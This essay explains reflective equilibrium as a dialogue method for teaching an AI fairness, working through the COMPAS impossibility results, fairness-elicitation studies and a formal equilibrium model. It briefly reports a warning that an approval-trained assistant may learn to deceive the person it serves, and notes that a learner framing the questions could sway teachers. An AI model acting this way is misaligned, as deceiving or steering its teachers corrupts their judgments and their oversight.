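# Reflective equilibrium as a dialogue procedure for teaching an AI fairness

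## The conflict between fairness principles and verdicts, and Rawls's method for settling it

Reflective equilibrium is a method in moral philosophy for making a person's general principles agree with their judgments about particular cases. The person revises each in light of the other until the two agree, and the resulting state is also called reflective equilibrium. The American philosopher John Rawls named the method in 1971, and a few writers have since proposed using it with artificial intelligence. One way to use it is in a dialogue that teaches an AI system fairness. The system, or learner, asks people, its teachers, about cases, proposes principles that would account for their answers, and records what the teachers change when a principle and an answer disagree. Here, a principle is a general statement of what fairness requires, and a verdict is a judgment that a particular case is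 fair or unfair.

### One court tool, two measures of fairness

Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants whom police are likely to arrest again. The defendants fall into two groups of 1,000, and the court later compares the flags with the arrests.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Rearrested, and flagged beforehand | 400 | 160 |
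| Not rearrested, but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Flag precision | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| Detection rate | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

Flag precision, the share of flagged people for whom the prediction comes true, is 80% in both groups, so a judge can infer the same chance of a new arrest from a flag on a defendant from either group. The tool also flags the same share of the people in each group who are later arrested again. But among people who are not arrested again, it flags 20% in group A and only 5% in group B.

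A teacher might hold the principle that a tool is fair when its flag means the same in every group, and this tool meets that standard. But when she sees the last row, she may well say that the tool treats group A unfairly, because people in A who will have no further arrest are four times as likely to be flagged as such people in B. Her verdict then contradicts her principle. She could switch to the principle that false-alarm rates should be equal. The court could comply, without changing group A or the detection rate, by flagging another 120 people in group B who will have no new arrest. That would raise B's false-alarm rate to 20% and lower its flag precision to 50%. If she finds this unfair too, her verdict contradicts her second principle as well.

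### Why better engineering rarely removes the conflict

A real dispute had this shape. Journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's maker, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are compatible, and that the second, given how often each group reoffended, produces the first. Her argument rests on one equation:

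FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends or, in the court example, is arrested again, and FNR is the miss rate, the share of those people whom the tool fails to flag. FPR is the false-alarm rate, and PPV is flag precision.

The equation follows from counting flags. Correct flags go to a share p(1 − FNR) of the whole group, and there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every correct flag. Multiplying the two gives the false alarms as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share of people with no new arrest, gives the false-alarm rate. This rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the fourfold gap comes entirely from p/(1 − p).

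So anyone who wants equal false-alarm rates has to accept a worse result on some other measure. Raising B's rate to 20% lowers precision in B, as shown above. Lowering A's rate to 5% while holding precision at 80% means that the tool can catch only 20% of the people in A who go on to a new arrest, down from 80%. When base rates are unequal, the only useful exception is a flag precision of 100%, which makes the middle factor of the equation zero, so neither group has any false alarms.

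In the COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates, a tool with the same precision and miss rate for both groups would have a false-alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The gap ProPublica found was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended.

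Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes-or-no flag. The result concerns three conditions. Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, about 30% of the people who receive a score of 0.3 turn out to have the predicted property, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class requires that people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who do not have it. All three conditions can hold together only if the tool predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

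A short calculation shows why. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in a group must add up to the number of people in it who have the property. Write p for the share of the group with the property, x for the average score of the people without it, and y for the average score of the people with it. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means that the tool is certain about everyone and always right. The factor p/(1 − p) also causes the conflict in Chouldechova's equation.

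Settling for approximate fairness does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The same limit applies to any scorer, including a panel of human judges. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up, and Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The teacher can learn from the mathematics that she cannot keep all three conditions, but not which one to drop.

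### From Goodman's logic to Rawls's ethics

The idea that rules and cases can correct each other was worked out for logic before it had a name. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* traces it to *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), in which Nelson Goodman asked what justifies a rule of inference. He answered that a rule is justified by fitting the particular inferences people accept, and that people should give up an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to give up. For example, a gambler who bets on red because black has come up five times may feel that his inference is sound. Once he sees that it conflicts with rules of probability he relies on everywhere else, he has good reason to abandon the bet and keep the rules.

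By then Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, had described a similar procedure for moral questions. He starts with competent judges, whom he identifies by general qualities such as knowledge and open-mindedness, not by their moral opinions. He then takes the judgments they make in favourable conditions and looks for what he calls an explication of them, which is a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same judgment in each case. The set should be as small as possible, and Rawls remarks that nothing is gained by having a separate principle for each case.

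An explication of this kind only describes what the judges already think, so Rawls adds tests of whether its principles are reasonable. Principles are more reasonable if they fit the judgments, win acceptance from competent judges after open discussion, and resolve cases that people had found hard. The remaining test matters most for a teaching dialogue, because in it the principle corrects the judgments. A principle passes if, when it conflicts with some group of judgments, people come to feel on reflection that the judgments were mistaken. In Rawls's example, people often condemn someone for a character trait that the person could not have changed by choosing differently. When reminded of the rule that nobody deserves moral condemnation for such a trait, they often withdraw the blame and keep the rule. Rawls thinks it desirable to find the cause of the error, perhaps a false belief about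 the facts or a narrow bias, but he does not require it.

*A Theory of Justice* (1971) named the method and centred it on revising principles to fit judgments and judgments to fit principles. It starts from what Rawls calls considered judgments, which people hold with confidence and form in conditions that favour good judgment (they know the facts, they are calm, they have nothing to gain). These can be general as well as particular, so a teacher's conviction that group membership should not count against anyone enters the process alongside her verdict on the court tool. Some convictions, such as the belief that racial discrimination is unjust, serve as provisional fixed points, and Rawls allowed that a person's whole sense of justice might shift.

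The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a good example of people revising a verdict. Many people first think that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. After working through a variety of cases, they may notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race, so a rule that treats the old and the young differently creates no inequality between people if it applies across their whole lives. Some then change their minds about rationing by age but not about rationing by race.

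With the court tool, the principle might change instead. Chouldechova points out that some risk scores are used to direct people to support, so a high score is more like a benefit than a penalty. A teacher who learns this may find that her objection to the 100 false alarms in group A depended on what a flag leads to. She could then bring principle and verdict into agreement by restricting the principle, so that it requires equal false-alarm rates only where a flag leads to detention or a harsher sentence. Another teacher with the same initial verdict might do so by deciding that equal flag precision was right all along and withdrawing the verdict.

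### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In 1974 Rawls distinguished two versions of the method, which differ in how much else a person has to consider along the way. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she looks for principles that match her initial judgments and makes only small changes to those judgments. The result is an orderly description of her moral outlook, much as a grammar describes how a native speaker already talks. A utilitarian and a libertarian can each reach a narrow equilibrium, and the procedure gives no basis for choosing between their views.

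In wide reflective equilibrium, as the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, the person also considers a broad range of rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from psychology, economics and other fields. She may revise any of her judgments in response. For the court tool, one background question is what an arrest measures. If police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, part of the difference between 500 and 200 rearrests reflects patrols rather than conduct, and a teacher who had accepted equal flag precision might no longer do so. Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the wide version, added that a background theory must have some independent support, so a theory of policing that a teacher believes only because she already thinks the tool is unfair adds nothing to the case against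 the tool.

No one could carry out the wide version literally, because there is no end to the principles and arguments a person could consider. Rawls compared his theory with a few familiar rivals and claimed only to have moved closer to the ideal. Joseph Raz objected that telling people to weigh all relevant arguments gives them no method, since it sends them back to ordinary philosophical dispute. T. M. Scanlon largely accepts this objection, but he replies that the method does rule out treating any class of judgments as settled, or as worthless, before reflection begins. That is a fair defence of the method as a philosophy of justification, but whoever builds the dialogue software must still decide nearly everything, including which cases to raise, which rival principles to mention, and when to stop.

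### What dialogue adds to rules and labelled cases

It would be simpler to teach a machine a written rule, most obviously one of the measures in the table, but the impossibility results make this less attractive. Teachers who require equal flag precision must accept a false-alarm gap in every population where base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, and they will usually have chosen the rule before seeing any such population. Brophy (2025), a philosopher at High Point University, objects to fixed moral rules for language models on broader grounds in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*. Abstract principles need interpretation in each new context, and the combinations of morally relevant details multiply too fast for anyone to list them in advance.

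Alternatively, the teachers could label many cases as fair or unfair and let the system find the pattern, but one label fits many patterns. Suppose a teacher marks the court tool "unfair". She may be objecting to the false-alarm rates, or to the tool flagging half of group A and a fifth of group B, a gap that would remain even if no flag were ever wrong. Or she may distrust arrests as a measure of anything. These objections lead to different verdicts on the next tool, and more labels separate them only if someone thinks to include cases where the verdicts differ. Brophy adds that a system which learns purely from data picks up whatever is wrong with the data.

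A file of labels also gives the learner no way to apply Rawls's test of a principle against contrary judgments, because someone has to ask the person who made the judgment whether it or the principle now seems mistaken. In a dialogue, the learner can ask. For example, it can tell the teacher that her last three verdicts imply flagging 120 more people in group B, and she can accept that or take back one of the verdicts.

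Social researchers have used a similar method without AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of social disadvantage in which Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, presented their own theory to the interviewees, and revised it in response. The entry also reports a worry that asking the public for theories is too demanding, because people may hold no general principles or conflicting ones. Some philosophers therefore prefer to collect only the public's verdicts on cases and do the theorising themselves. In a teaching dialogue, the learner would do much of the theorising, which would ease the burden on the teachers but also give the learner considerable power, since it would propose the principles.

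### Who has proposed the method for AI

Brophy makes the fullest philosophical case. He claims that the training of large language models already resembles wide reflective equilibrium, because developers start from messy human judgments, filter them, apply organising principles, test the result and repeat. His main example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers against a written list of principles. Brophy sees a decisive difference, however, in that the model's answers change to fit the principles while the principles stay fixed. He wants the principles open to revision too, and he offers reflective equilibrium as a heuristic for judging and improving current practice, with the caveat that a language model may lack a human deliberator's understanding. To the objection that people can reach many different equilibria, he answers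 that these can be compared as scientists compare theories, by scope, simplicity and fit with evidence. Such comparisons may rule out some equilibria, but it is less clear that they would give a reason to prefer one of the two teachers above, whose principles are equally simple and cover the same cases.

*A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes nearer to an actual dialogue. It describes reflective equilibrium as an inner monologue and suggests turning it into a conversation between a person and an AI assistant that knows her well. The assistant points out facts she has missed, similar cases that she decided differently, and biases that may be affecting her. She decides what to accept, and her decision shapes what the assistant recommends next. The essay suggests that people would not necessarily converge, and that there would be perhaps as many equilibria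 as individuals, with a different AI system for each. It also warns that an assistant that learns only from a person's approval may learn to deceive her, by offering the easy suggestion when on reflection she would have preferred the uncomfortable one. As a partial remedy, it suggests a second AI system to argue against the first. The essay describes most of these ideas as very speculative.

In the most recent proposal, the draft paper *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that language models could support a computational form of wide reflective equilibrium by comparing principles, generating counterexamples, spotting inconsistent judgments and restating a conflict from several points of view. He confines the models to an advisory role and wants affected people to be able to correct and contest their output. He warns that models may produce "polished reconciliations where genuine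 disagreement remains". In the abstract, Neuman announces data comparing human and model judgments on moral dilemmas, but the draft only describes the tests such a comparison would need and reports no results.

The proposals give the AI different roles. Brophy's model needs to be brought into equilibrium itself, while Neuman's advises people who are seeking their own. The assistant in the LessWrong essay has both roles, since it helps a person revise her values and then acts on the revised version. A teaching dialogue also combines these roles, which causes most of its difficulties.

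### The procedure, and the doubts about where it ends

Put together, the dialogue runs as follows.

1. The people in charge choose the teachers and the cases, and keep the judgments that teachers made in good conditions. These verdicts and principles are the starting point.
2. The learner proposes principles that account for a teacher's verdicts, preferring simple principles with wide reach that stay close to what the teacher first said.
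3. Where a principle and a verdict conflict, the learner shows the teacher both. She decides which to revise, and the learner records the change and looks for the conflicts that it creates.
4. With several teachers, either each reaches a separate equilibrium and somebody combines the results, or all of them work towards a joint equilibrium, a single set of principles and verdicts that each accepts.
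5. The dialogue stops when nobody wants a further revision. The principles and verdicts that remain are the endpoint. Somebody then has to check that the learner has in fact learned them, and decide how far to trust them in cases that the teachers cannot judge.

The procedure is worthwhile only if its endpoint reflects what the teachers think on reflection, and there are three reasons to doubt that it will. One is that the endpoint may depend on where the teachers start. Richard Brandt objected that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief is no evidence for it, so a coherent set of such beliefs may be a coherent fiction. A teacher who begins with a firm prejudice against group A could finish with a more coherent version of it. Defenders answer that wide reflection exposes prejudices to criticism. It may, but the person reflecting still decides whether the criticism succeeds. Rawls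 conceded in 1971 that the judgments a person starts with may affect the principles she settles on, and he set the question aside. A philosopher describing his own sense of justice can do that, but it is harder to justify when the principles will govern a court tool and the people it flags had no part in the dialogue.

Rawls made the same concession about the "course of reflection itself", which includes the order in which a person considers things. A teacher who first hears that 80% of flags come true in both groups may build her principles around precision and treat the false-alarm gap as a regrettable side effect. If she had first heard about the false-alarm rates of 20% and 5%, she might have done the reverse. The endpoint would then be path-dependent, meaning that it would depend on the order of the steps as well as on what she believed. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015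 that the order and wording of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect.

The remaining doubt is that the learner may sway the teacher's judgments. In Rawls's version, the person who revises her judgments also chooses which conflicts to think about, but in the dialogue the learner chooses them, words the question and suggests the repair. If it raises the 100 false alarms in group A and immediately offers equal false-alarm rates as the natural remedy, the teacher may agree, sincerely and for good reasons, to a principle she would have rejected if the learner had started with the 120 extra people the principle would flag in group B.

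## Choosing the teachers, the cases and the judgments that count

Before the learner asks its first question, the people who run the dialogue decide whom to ask, which cases to show and which judgments to admit. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to fix later because teachers can revise only admitted judgments about cases they have seen.

### Which judgments to admit

Rawls counted only considered judgments, which excludes any that a person makes hesitantly, while upset, without knowing the facts, or with something to gain or lose. The philosopher David Lewis was more permissive. He regarded intuitions as opinions, some firmer than others, and thought the philosopher's job was to bring them all into equilibrium.

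The confidence requirement is easy to apply but hard to defend. Joseph Raz pointed out that a judgment held with little confidence will probably be rejected during reflection anyway, and that this is no reason to exclude it beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who is also somewhat drawn, without much confidence, to equality and liberty. The requirement keeps this person's commitments and removes the doubts that reflection might have strengthened. A teacher's firm prejudice against one group of defendants would also pass.

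Admitting every judgment also has drawbacks. The learner has to find principles that fit the verdicts a teacher gave in anger or because of a false rumour, as well as her careful ones. The more contradictions her record contains, the more freedom the learner has to choose which of them to raise. T. M. Scanlon accepts a modest confidence filter on practical grounds, because nobody can account for every judgment a person makes.

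Some philosophers want a stricter filter that also removes unjustified beliefs. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath observe that someone could be calm, informed and confident in judging that morality requires killing at random, and Rawls's filter would admit that judgment. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that the reflection is meant to work out which beliefs are unjustified. In a teaching dialogue, the stricter filter would also require someone to list the unjustified beliefs beforehand, and that person would settle part of the outcome alone. Correcting a teacher's factual errors before recording her verdict seems much less risky.

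*What Constitutes AI Harms and/or Unfairness?*, a 2026 study of educators by Karumbaiah, Yin and Brighouse, treats the reliability of a judgment as a matter of degree. A judgment is less reliable if it suits the person's own interests, if she absorbed it uncritically from her surroundings, if others reasonably dispute it, or if it changes over time. None of these signs is decisive, and she can suspend a judgment and reinstate it later. Software could allow this by storing every judgment with the teacher's confidence in it and any of these signs. Hesitant judgments can be worth keeping. One educator in the study said "I don't have a clear yes or no here", and added that talking the case through had shown what information was missing.

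### Whom to ask

The requirement that teachers have no personal stake causes more trouble, because people with a stake often know best how a tool's mistakes harm people. A strict version would bar from teaching every defendant whom the court tool might flag.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, partly avoided this problem. They recruited 30 people without AI expertise, all potential loan applicants, to assess a model that rates credit as good or bad. Earlier research had found that people think a system is fairer when it favours them, so the researchers did not tell participants how the model would rate them personally. Participants therefore had no stake in a particular result, but they kept a general interest in fair lending. This approach would not work for someone a bank has already refused.

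Experts would probably have taught the system something different. According to Luo and colleagues, AI experts who use the same data often check for unfairness on only three features: age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The lay participants chose six features on average, and 15 participants included whether an applicant had given a telephone number. They were also stricter, with average limits between 3% and 6% for some of the most common combinations of feature and fairness measure, whereas experts often tolerate a gap of 10% or 20% between groups. However, none of the tasks asked participants to give up accuracy in return, which made it easier to be strict. The experts did not do the same tasks, so the comparison is with their published practice.

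There is also a philosophical argument for asking people who don't specialize in ethics. Verdicts used to test principles should be independent of them, and philosophers have often already adjusted their verdicts to fit their theories. Avner de-Shalit, who worked on the interviews about social disadvantage, suggests walking through different parts of a city and starting discussions with the people one meets.

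A sample of the general public has no particular stake, but real samples are rarely random. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) used workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Of these workers, 74% were liberal and 67% were aged 25 to 40, compared with 33% and 20% of the US population. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) asked 43 undergraduates about criminal defendants. They warn that their results should not guide changes to the COMPAS tool, because it did not affect the students. They suggest that inmates would be more suitable judges, but did not use them because they are harder to reach.

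Comparisons within studies have found little difference between groups of teachers. In Srivastava and colleagues' crime scenario, the same principle fitted 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives, and 82% of white and 72% of other participants. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) saw no difference between eight people from social work programmes and four parents. The researchers found the parents through parent groups and their own social media, so perhaps none of these parents had ever been the subject of a child abuse report. These comparisons could easily miss a real difference between the people who use a tool and the people it harms.

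Researchers can also narrow the range of views after recruiting. Luo and colleagues analysed only 26 of their 30 participants. They excluded the other four, who thought a fair lender should simply look at the features that show whether a person can repay, because the study concerned fairness in a model's results. That was reasonable for their research question, but in a teaching dialogue it would remove a conception of fairness before anyone had argued against it.

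*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) raises the more basic objection that studies of this kind implicitly assume people are good judges of fairness and treat their answers as a "ground truth". The objection applies to Srivastava and colleagues, who argue that the most appropriate definition of fairness is the one that reflects people's idea of it. It has less force against a dialogue in which verdicts are open to revision, although the same people still do the revising.

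### Twenty-nine educators and six scenarios

Karumbaiah and colleagues' study comes closest to a teaching dialogue, because they designed their scenarios, and analysed how participants compared them, with reflective equilibrium in mind. They ran workshops with 14 educators in the United States and 15 in the Philippines, nearly all of them schoolteachers or university lecturers. All but two had used AI tools before. The participants considered an AI tool that gives automated feedback on student essays, in six types of scenario:

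1. One group learns more, and the other loses nothing.
2. One group learns more, and the other learns less than it would with a feasible alternative.
3. Everyone learns more, but one group gains most. In one version the learning itself is what matters, and in the other it is a competitive advantage such as college admission.
4. A group learns less in the short term and more in the long term.
5. Everyone learns more, and a historically disadvantaged group gains most.
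6. Learning will very probably improve, but there is a small risk of harm to learning or, in another version, of exposing students to racist, sexist or xenophobic content.

The participants filled in a survey and discussed the scenarios in groups of three or four. Representatives of the small groups then presented their views in a whole-group discussion. They did not have to reach a consensus. At the end, the participants repeated the survey, which asked whether AI tools can reinforce bias or unfair treatment in six areas of their work, such as assessment and lesson planning. They answered on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

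More participants increased their agreement after the workshop than decreased it, and the shift was statistically significant (p = 0.0039) and large by the usual standard (r = 0.62). Agreement rose significantly in five of the six areas. In the sixth, teachers' reflection on their own work, the rise was just short of significant (p = 0.0522). But the median stayed at 3 in every area, so the typical participant agreed with the statement both before and after the workshop. Neither the answers (p = 0.30) nor how much they changed (p = 0.82) differed significantly between the two countries.

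In the discussions, participants largely agreed that the tool was acceptable when one group gained and nobody lost. They mostly accepted larger gains for a disadvantaged group too, and one compared these to the extra resources schools already give underserved students. They disagreed when the tool left somebody worse off. Some thought more learning overall could justify a loss to one group, while another said it felt like "sacrificing some students for efficiency". They also disagreed about competitive advantage, and about whether even a small chance of racist content was tolerable.

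The participants did not converge on a single rule. Many gave conditional verdicts, and comparing scenarios helped them find the conditions. One participant accepted unequal gains until the college admissions version came up, then realised that the context changed how unfair the gains seemed. The two versions of that scenario differ only in what the learning is for, so the comparison showed which fact the verdict depended on. A learner could use that fact to restrict a principle.

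The survey result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because the study describes no control group. Participants' scores could have risen because they answered the same questions twice, heard colleagues' worries or wanted to please the organisers. Karumbaiah and colleagues list the last of these, social desirability, as a subject for future work. The scenarios may also have contributed to the rise, since most involve harm, risk or unequal gains from using AI and none is about whether withholding the tool would be unfair. A workshop built around that question might have lowered the scores. Because the survey measured concern about AI, it cannot show whether participants' principles and verdicts fitted together better at the end.

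### Cases that separate one principle from another

A case helps to choose between two principles only if they give different verdicts on it. Suppose a teacher objects to unequal false-alarm and miss rates, and in every case she judges, the two groups have the same rearrest rate. Any tool that makes errors at equal rates in such groups also flags equal shares of them. She will therefore approve only tools that satisfy demographic parity, the principle that a tool should flag the same share of each group. Unless some case includes a tool that flags equal shares but makes errors at unequal rates, the learner may well conclude that demographic parity is her principle, because it is simpler. The learner would discover this mistake only when it encountered groups with different rearrest rates.

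Choosing cases at random does not reliably prevent this. Jung and colleagues showed each student 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data, without saying who had reoffended, and asked whether the two should receive equal treatment. In one pair, a white man of 25 had six prior offences and a black man of 29 had ten. A student who wanted equal treatment might think that both records are long, or might discount the black man's because of heavier policing, and the learner cannot tell which from the answer alone. The students made 1,432 demands for equal treatment, which an algorithm tried to satisfy while predicting as accurately as possible. Some students' demands reduced accuracy far more than others'. Among students who made about 16 demands, the error rates differed by almost 8 percentage points, on a scale that ran only from 32% to 50%.

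Pairs of cases that differ in one feature are easier to interpret. Cheng and colleagues showed 12 participants pairs of fictional child abuse reports, modelled on data from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where a prediction tool helps hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. Five pairs differed in a single feature and nine in two or more. When only the child's gender, the family's race or the alleged abuser's gender differed, at least 10 of the 12 participants gave both cases equal priority. When only the child's age differed, six put the younger child first and five treated the children equally. All 12 agreed on just one pair, in which one allegation was more serious. Pairs with many differences overloaded people, and one participant resorted to counting the points on each side.

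But single-feature pairs are also biased. Drawing attention to one difference encourages the teacher to think it should not matter, and comparing two people cannot show how false-alarm rates differ between groups. A dialogue that used only such pairs would favour the principle that group membership should never change a person's result. The court tool could satisfy that principle by using only arrest records, and the teacher might accept it without seeing the false-alarm rates of 20% and 5%.

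Studies using direct questions about groups have produced very different results. In the table, equalised odds means that false-alarm and miss rates are equal across groups, and counterfactual fairness means that changing one feature of a person, such as age, does not change the outcome.

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Most favoured principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 100 crowd workers per scenario | Which of two algorithms is more discriminatory | Demographic parity: 80% (crime), 73% (skin cancer) |
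| Cheng and colleagues | 12 social work students and parents | Whether a fair tool should meet each of three criteria | Equalised odds: 67% of answers, against 43% for demographic parity |
| Luo and colleagues | 26 potential loan applicants | Which measure suits each feature | Counterfactual fairness: 31 choices; demographic parity: none |

Differences in subject matter may explain part of this. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) concludes from earlier research that views of fairness vary considerably between fields. But it also cites a study of bail decisions in which people preferred equal false-alarm rates, and bail is close to the crime scenario in which Srivastava and colleagues found support for demographic parity. The design of the cases probably matters too.

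Each of Srivastava and colleagues' cases showed ten people, what they actually did, and what two algorithms had predicted. A program chose the cases from 9,262 possibilities. It began by giving each of four principles a probability of 25%, and after every answer it raised the probability of the principles that made that answer likely. It then picked the case it expected to best distinguish between the principles. In simulations, this method needed about 20 cases to identify a person's principle, while random selection needed at least 600. A learner could save its teachers much time in the same way, but the method can only identify principles it has been given.

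The main list of principles did not include equal false-alarm rates. Another version replaced demographic parity with them, and most participants could not be confidently matched to any principle, so false alarms were probably not their main concern. Participants may have favoured demographic parity partly because it is the easiest principle to apply, as it requires only counting predictions and ignores what people really did. When the researchers showed groups of 20 people the figures for every principle, demographic parity still matched 17 people in the crime scenario but only 9 in the cancer scenario.

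The two algorithms in each case were also equally accurate, so accuracy could not affect the choice. But in separate survey questions, participants gave accuracy more weight than equality when the stakes were high. A learner that had seen only the main cases would not have learned this.

Luo and colleagues' participants had much more to choose from. The software they used explained eight measures, with the strengths and weaknesses of each, and let them invent their own. It extended a tool from *EARN Fairness* (2024), which had collected the preferences of 18 people before they negotiated a shared choice. Participants spent about 85 minutes on the tasks on average. Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different features, and 10 changed their priorities during the tasks. Asking people for one favourite principle would have hidden most of that. But participants had read about the weaknesses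 of demographic parity before they passed it over, and the wording may have influenced them.

Teachers can interpret even a well-chosen question differently. In Cheng and colleagues' study, some participants took "should a fair algorithm have equal rates?" to ask whether equal rates are enough for fairness, others whether fairness requires them, and others whether somebody should force the algorithm to produce them. One participant endorsed equalised odds for every feature but did not want accuracy lowered to achieve it, which is the sort of conflict a dialogue is meant to resolve. The study also let participants search the data for cases they considered similar and pick out pairs that the algorithm had treated differently. In a teaching dialogue, this would let teachers raise conflicts that the learner had overlooked.

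## Fitting principles to one teacher's verdicts, step by step

Once the learner has a teacher's verdicts, it has to find principles that fit them and work out which verdicts those principles put in doubt. Philosophers have usually described this stage loosely, and some critics doubt that anyone could spell it out consistently. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered them with a formal model that a computer can run. The model describes one person adjusting her own views, not an AI learning from a teacher, but its rules are exact enough to show which parts of the work a learner could do and which choices would still need a person.

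### Sentences, arguments and three scores

The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about one topic, including the negation of each sentence. For the court tool, the pool might contain "the court tool is fair", its negation, and "a tool is unfair if its false-alarm rates differ between groups". A fixed list of valid arguments links the sentences. One argument might lead from the principle about false-alarm rates to the conclusion that the court tool is unfair. That step relies on the tool's rates being 20% and 5%, and whoever sets up the model can build such background facts into the arguments.

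The teacher's commitments are the sentences in the pool that she accepts, whether verdicts or principles. She cannot accept both a sentence and its direct negation, but her commitments may contradict each other in less obvious ways. She may also have no view on some sentences. The theory is a set of principles meant to organise her commitments. Any sentence can serve as a principle, but the theory as a whole must be consistent. Its content is everything that follows from it, including the principles themselves.

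Three scores measure how good a combination of theory and commitments is. In the formulas, N is the size of the pool, counting each sentence and its negation as one. Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments:

A = 1 − (D/N)²

D is a sum of penalties. Each commitment the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1. Each implication of the theory on which the teacher has no view adds 0.3, which gives her a mild reason to extend her views.

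Systematicity depends only on the theory:

S = 1 − ((n − 1)/m)²

Here n is the number of principles and m is the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with a single principle scores 1. Further principles lower the score, but by less if the theory implies many sentences. An empty theory scores 0.

Faithfulness measures how close the teacher has stayed to her starting point:

F = 1 − (D₀/N)²

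D₀ is the number of starting commitments that she has since reversed or withdrawn. New commitments cost nothing.

Beisbart and colleagues combine the scores in what they call the achievement function:

Z = w₁A + w₂S + w₃F

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are not negative and add up to 1. A combination of theory and commitments with the highest possible Z is a global optimum. If the theory also implies all of the commitments and nothing else, the combination is a full reflective equilibrium.

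The program looks for a high score in a loop:

1. Hold the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest Z.
2. Hold the theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest Z.
3. Repeat both steps until neither changes anything.

When several options tie, the program keeps the current one if it is among them, and otherwise picks one at random.

### A teacher who thinks the court tool is fair

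Suppose a teacher thinks that a bank's loan tool and software for catching exam cheats are unfair, and that the court tool is fair. The pool contains these three verdicts, one principle and all their negations, so N is 4. The principle is that a tool is unfair if its false-alarm rates differ between groups. The rates differ for all three tools, so the principle implies her verdicts on the loan tool and the exam software but contradicts her verdict on the court tool. Let the weights be 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

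The loop begins by looking for a theory. Three of the candidates are:

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false-alarm principle | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| A list of her three verdicts | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
| "The court tool is fair" | 0.669 | 1 | 0.818 |

Faithfulness is 1 in every row because she has not changed anything yet. The principle's account score includes a penalty of 1 for contradicting the court verdict and 0.3 for the principle itself, on which she has no view yet. D is therefore 1.3, and A is 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894. The list fits her verdicts better, but it uses three principles, and the single principle fits them nearly as well. No other theory scores higher than the false-alarm principle, so the program adopts it.

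Next, the program revises the commitments to suit the principle. It adds the principle to them, which costs no faithfulness, and then has three options for the court verdict:

| Court verdict | Account | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0.938 | 1 | 0.966 |
| Withdraw it and take no view | 0.994 | 0.938 | 0.991 |
| Reverse it | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

Reversing the verdict scores highest, and it makes the commitments match the theory's content exactly. Another round changes nothing, so the loop stops. The endpoint is a global optimum and a full equilibrium, in which the teacher holds that all three tools are unfair because their false-alarm rates differ. The weights that Beisbart and colleagues use in their examples (0.35, 0.55 and 0.10) lead to the same endpoint.

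Withdrawing the verdict could never have scored highest. When a theory contradicts a verdict, withdrawing it lowers the faithfulness score as much as reversing it does, and the account score still includes a penalty for having no view. Reversing therefore scores higher whenever account has any weight. Real teachers are often less decisive. This one might stop approving of the court tool without being ready to condemn it, but a learner that followed the formula would never suggest that she leave the question open.

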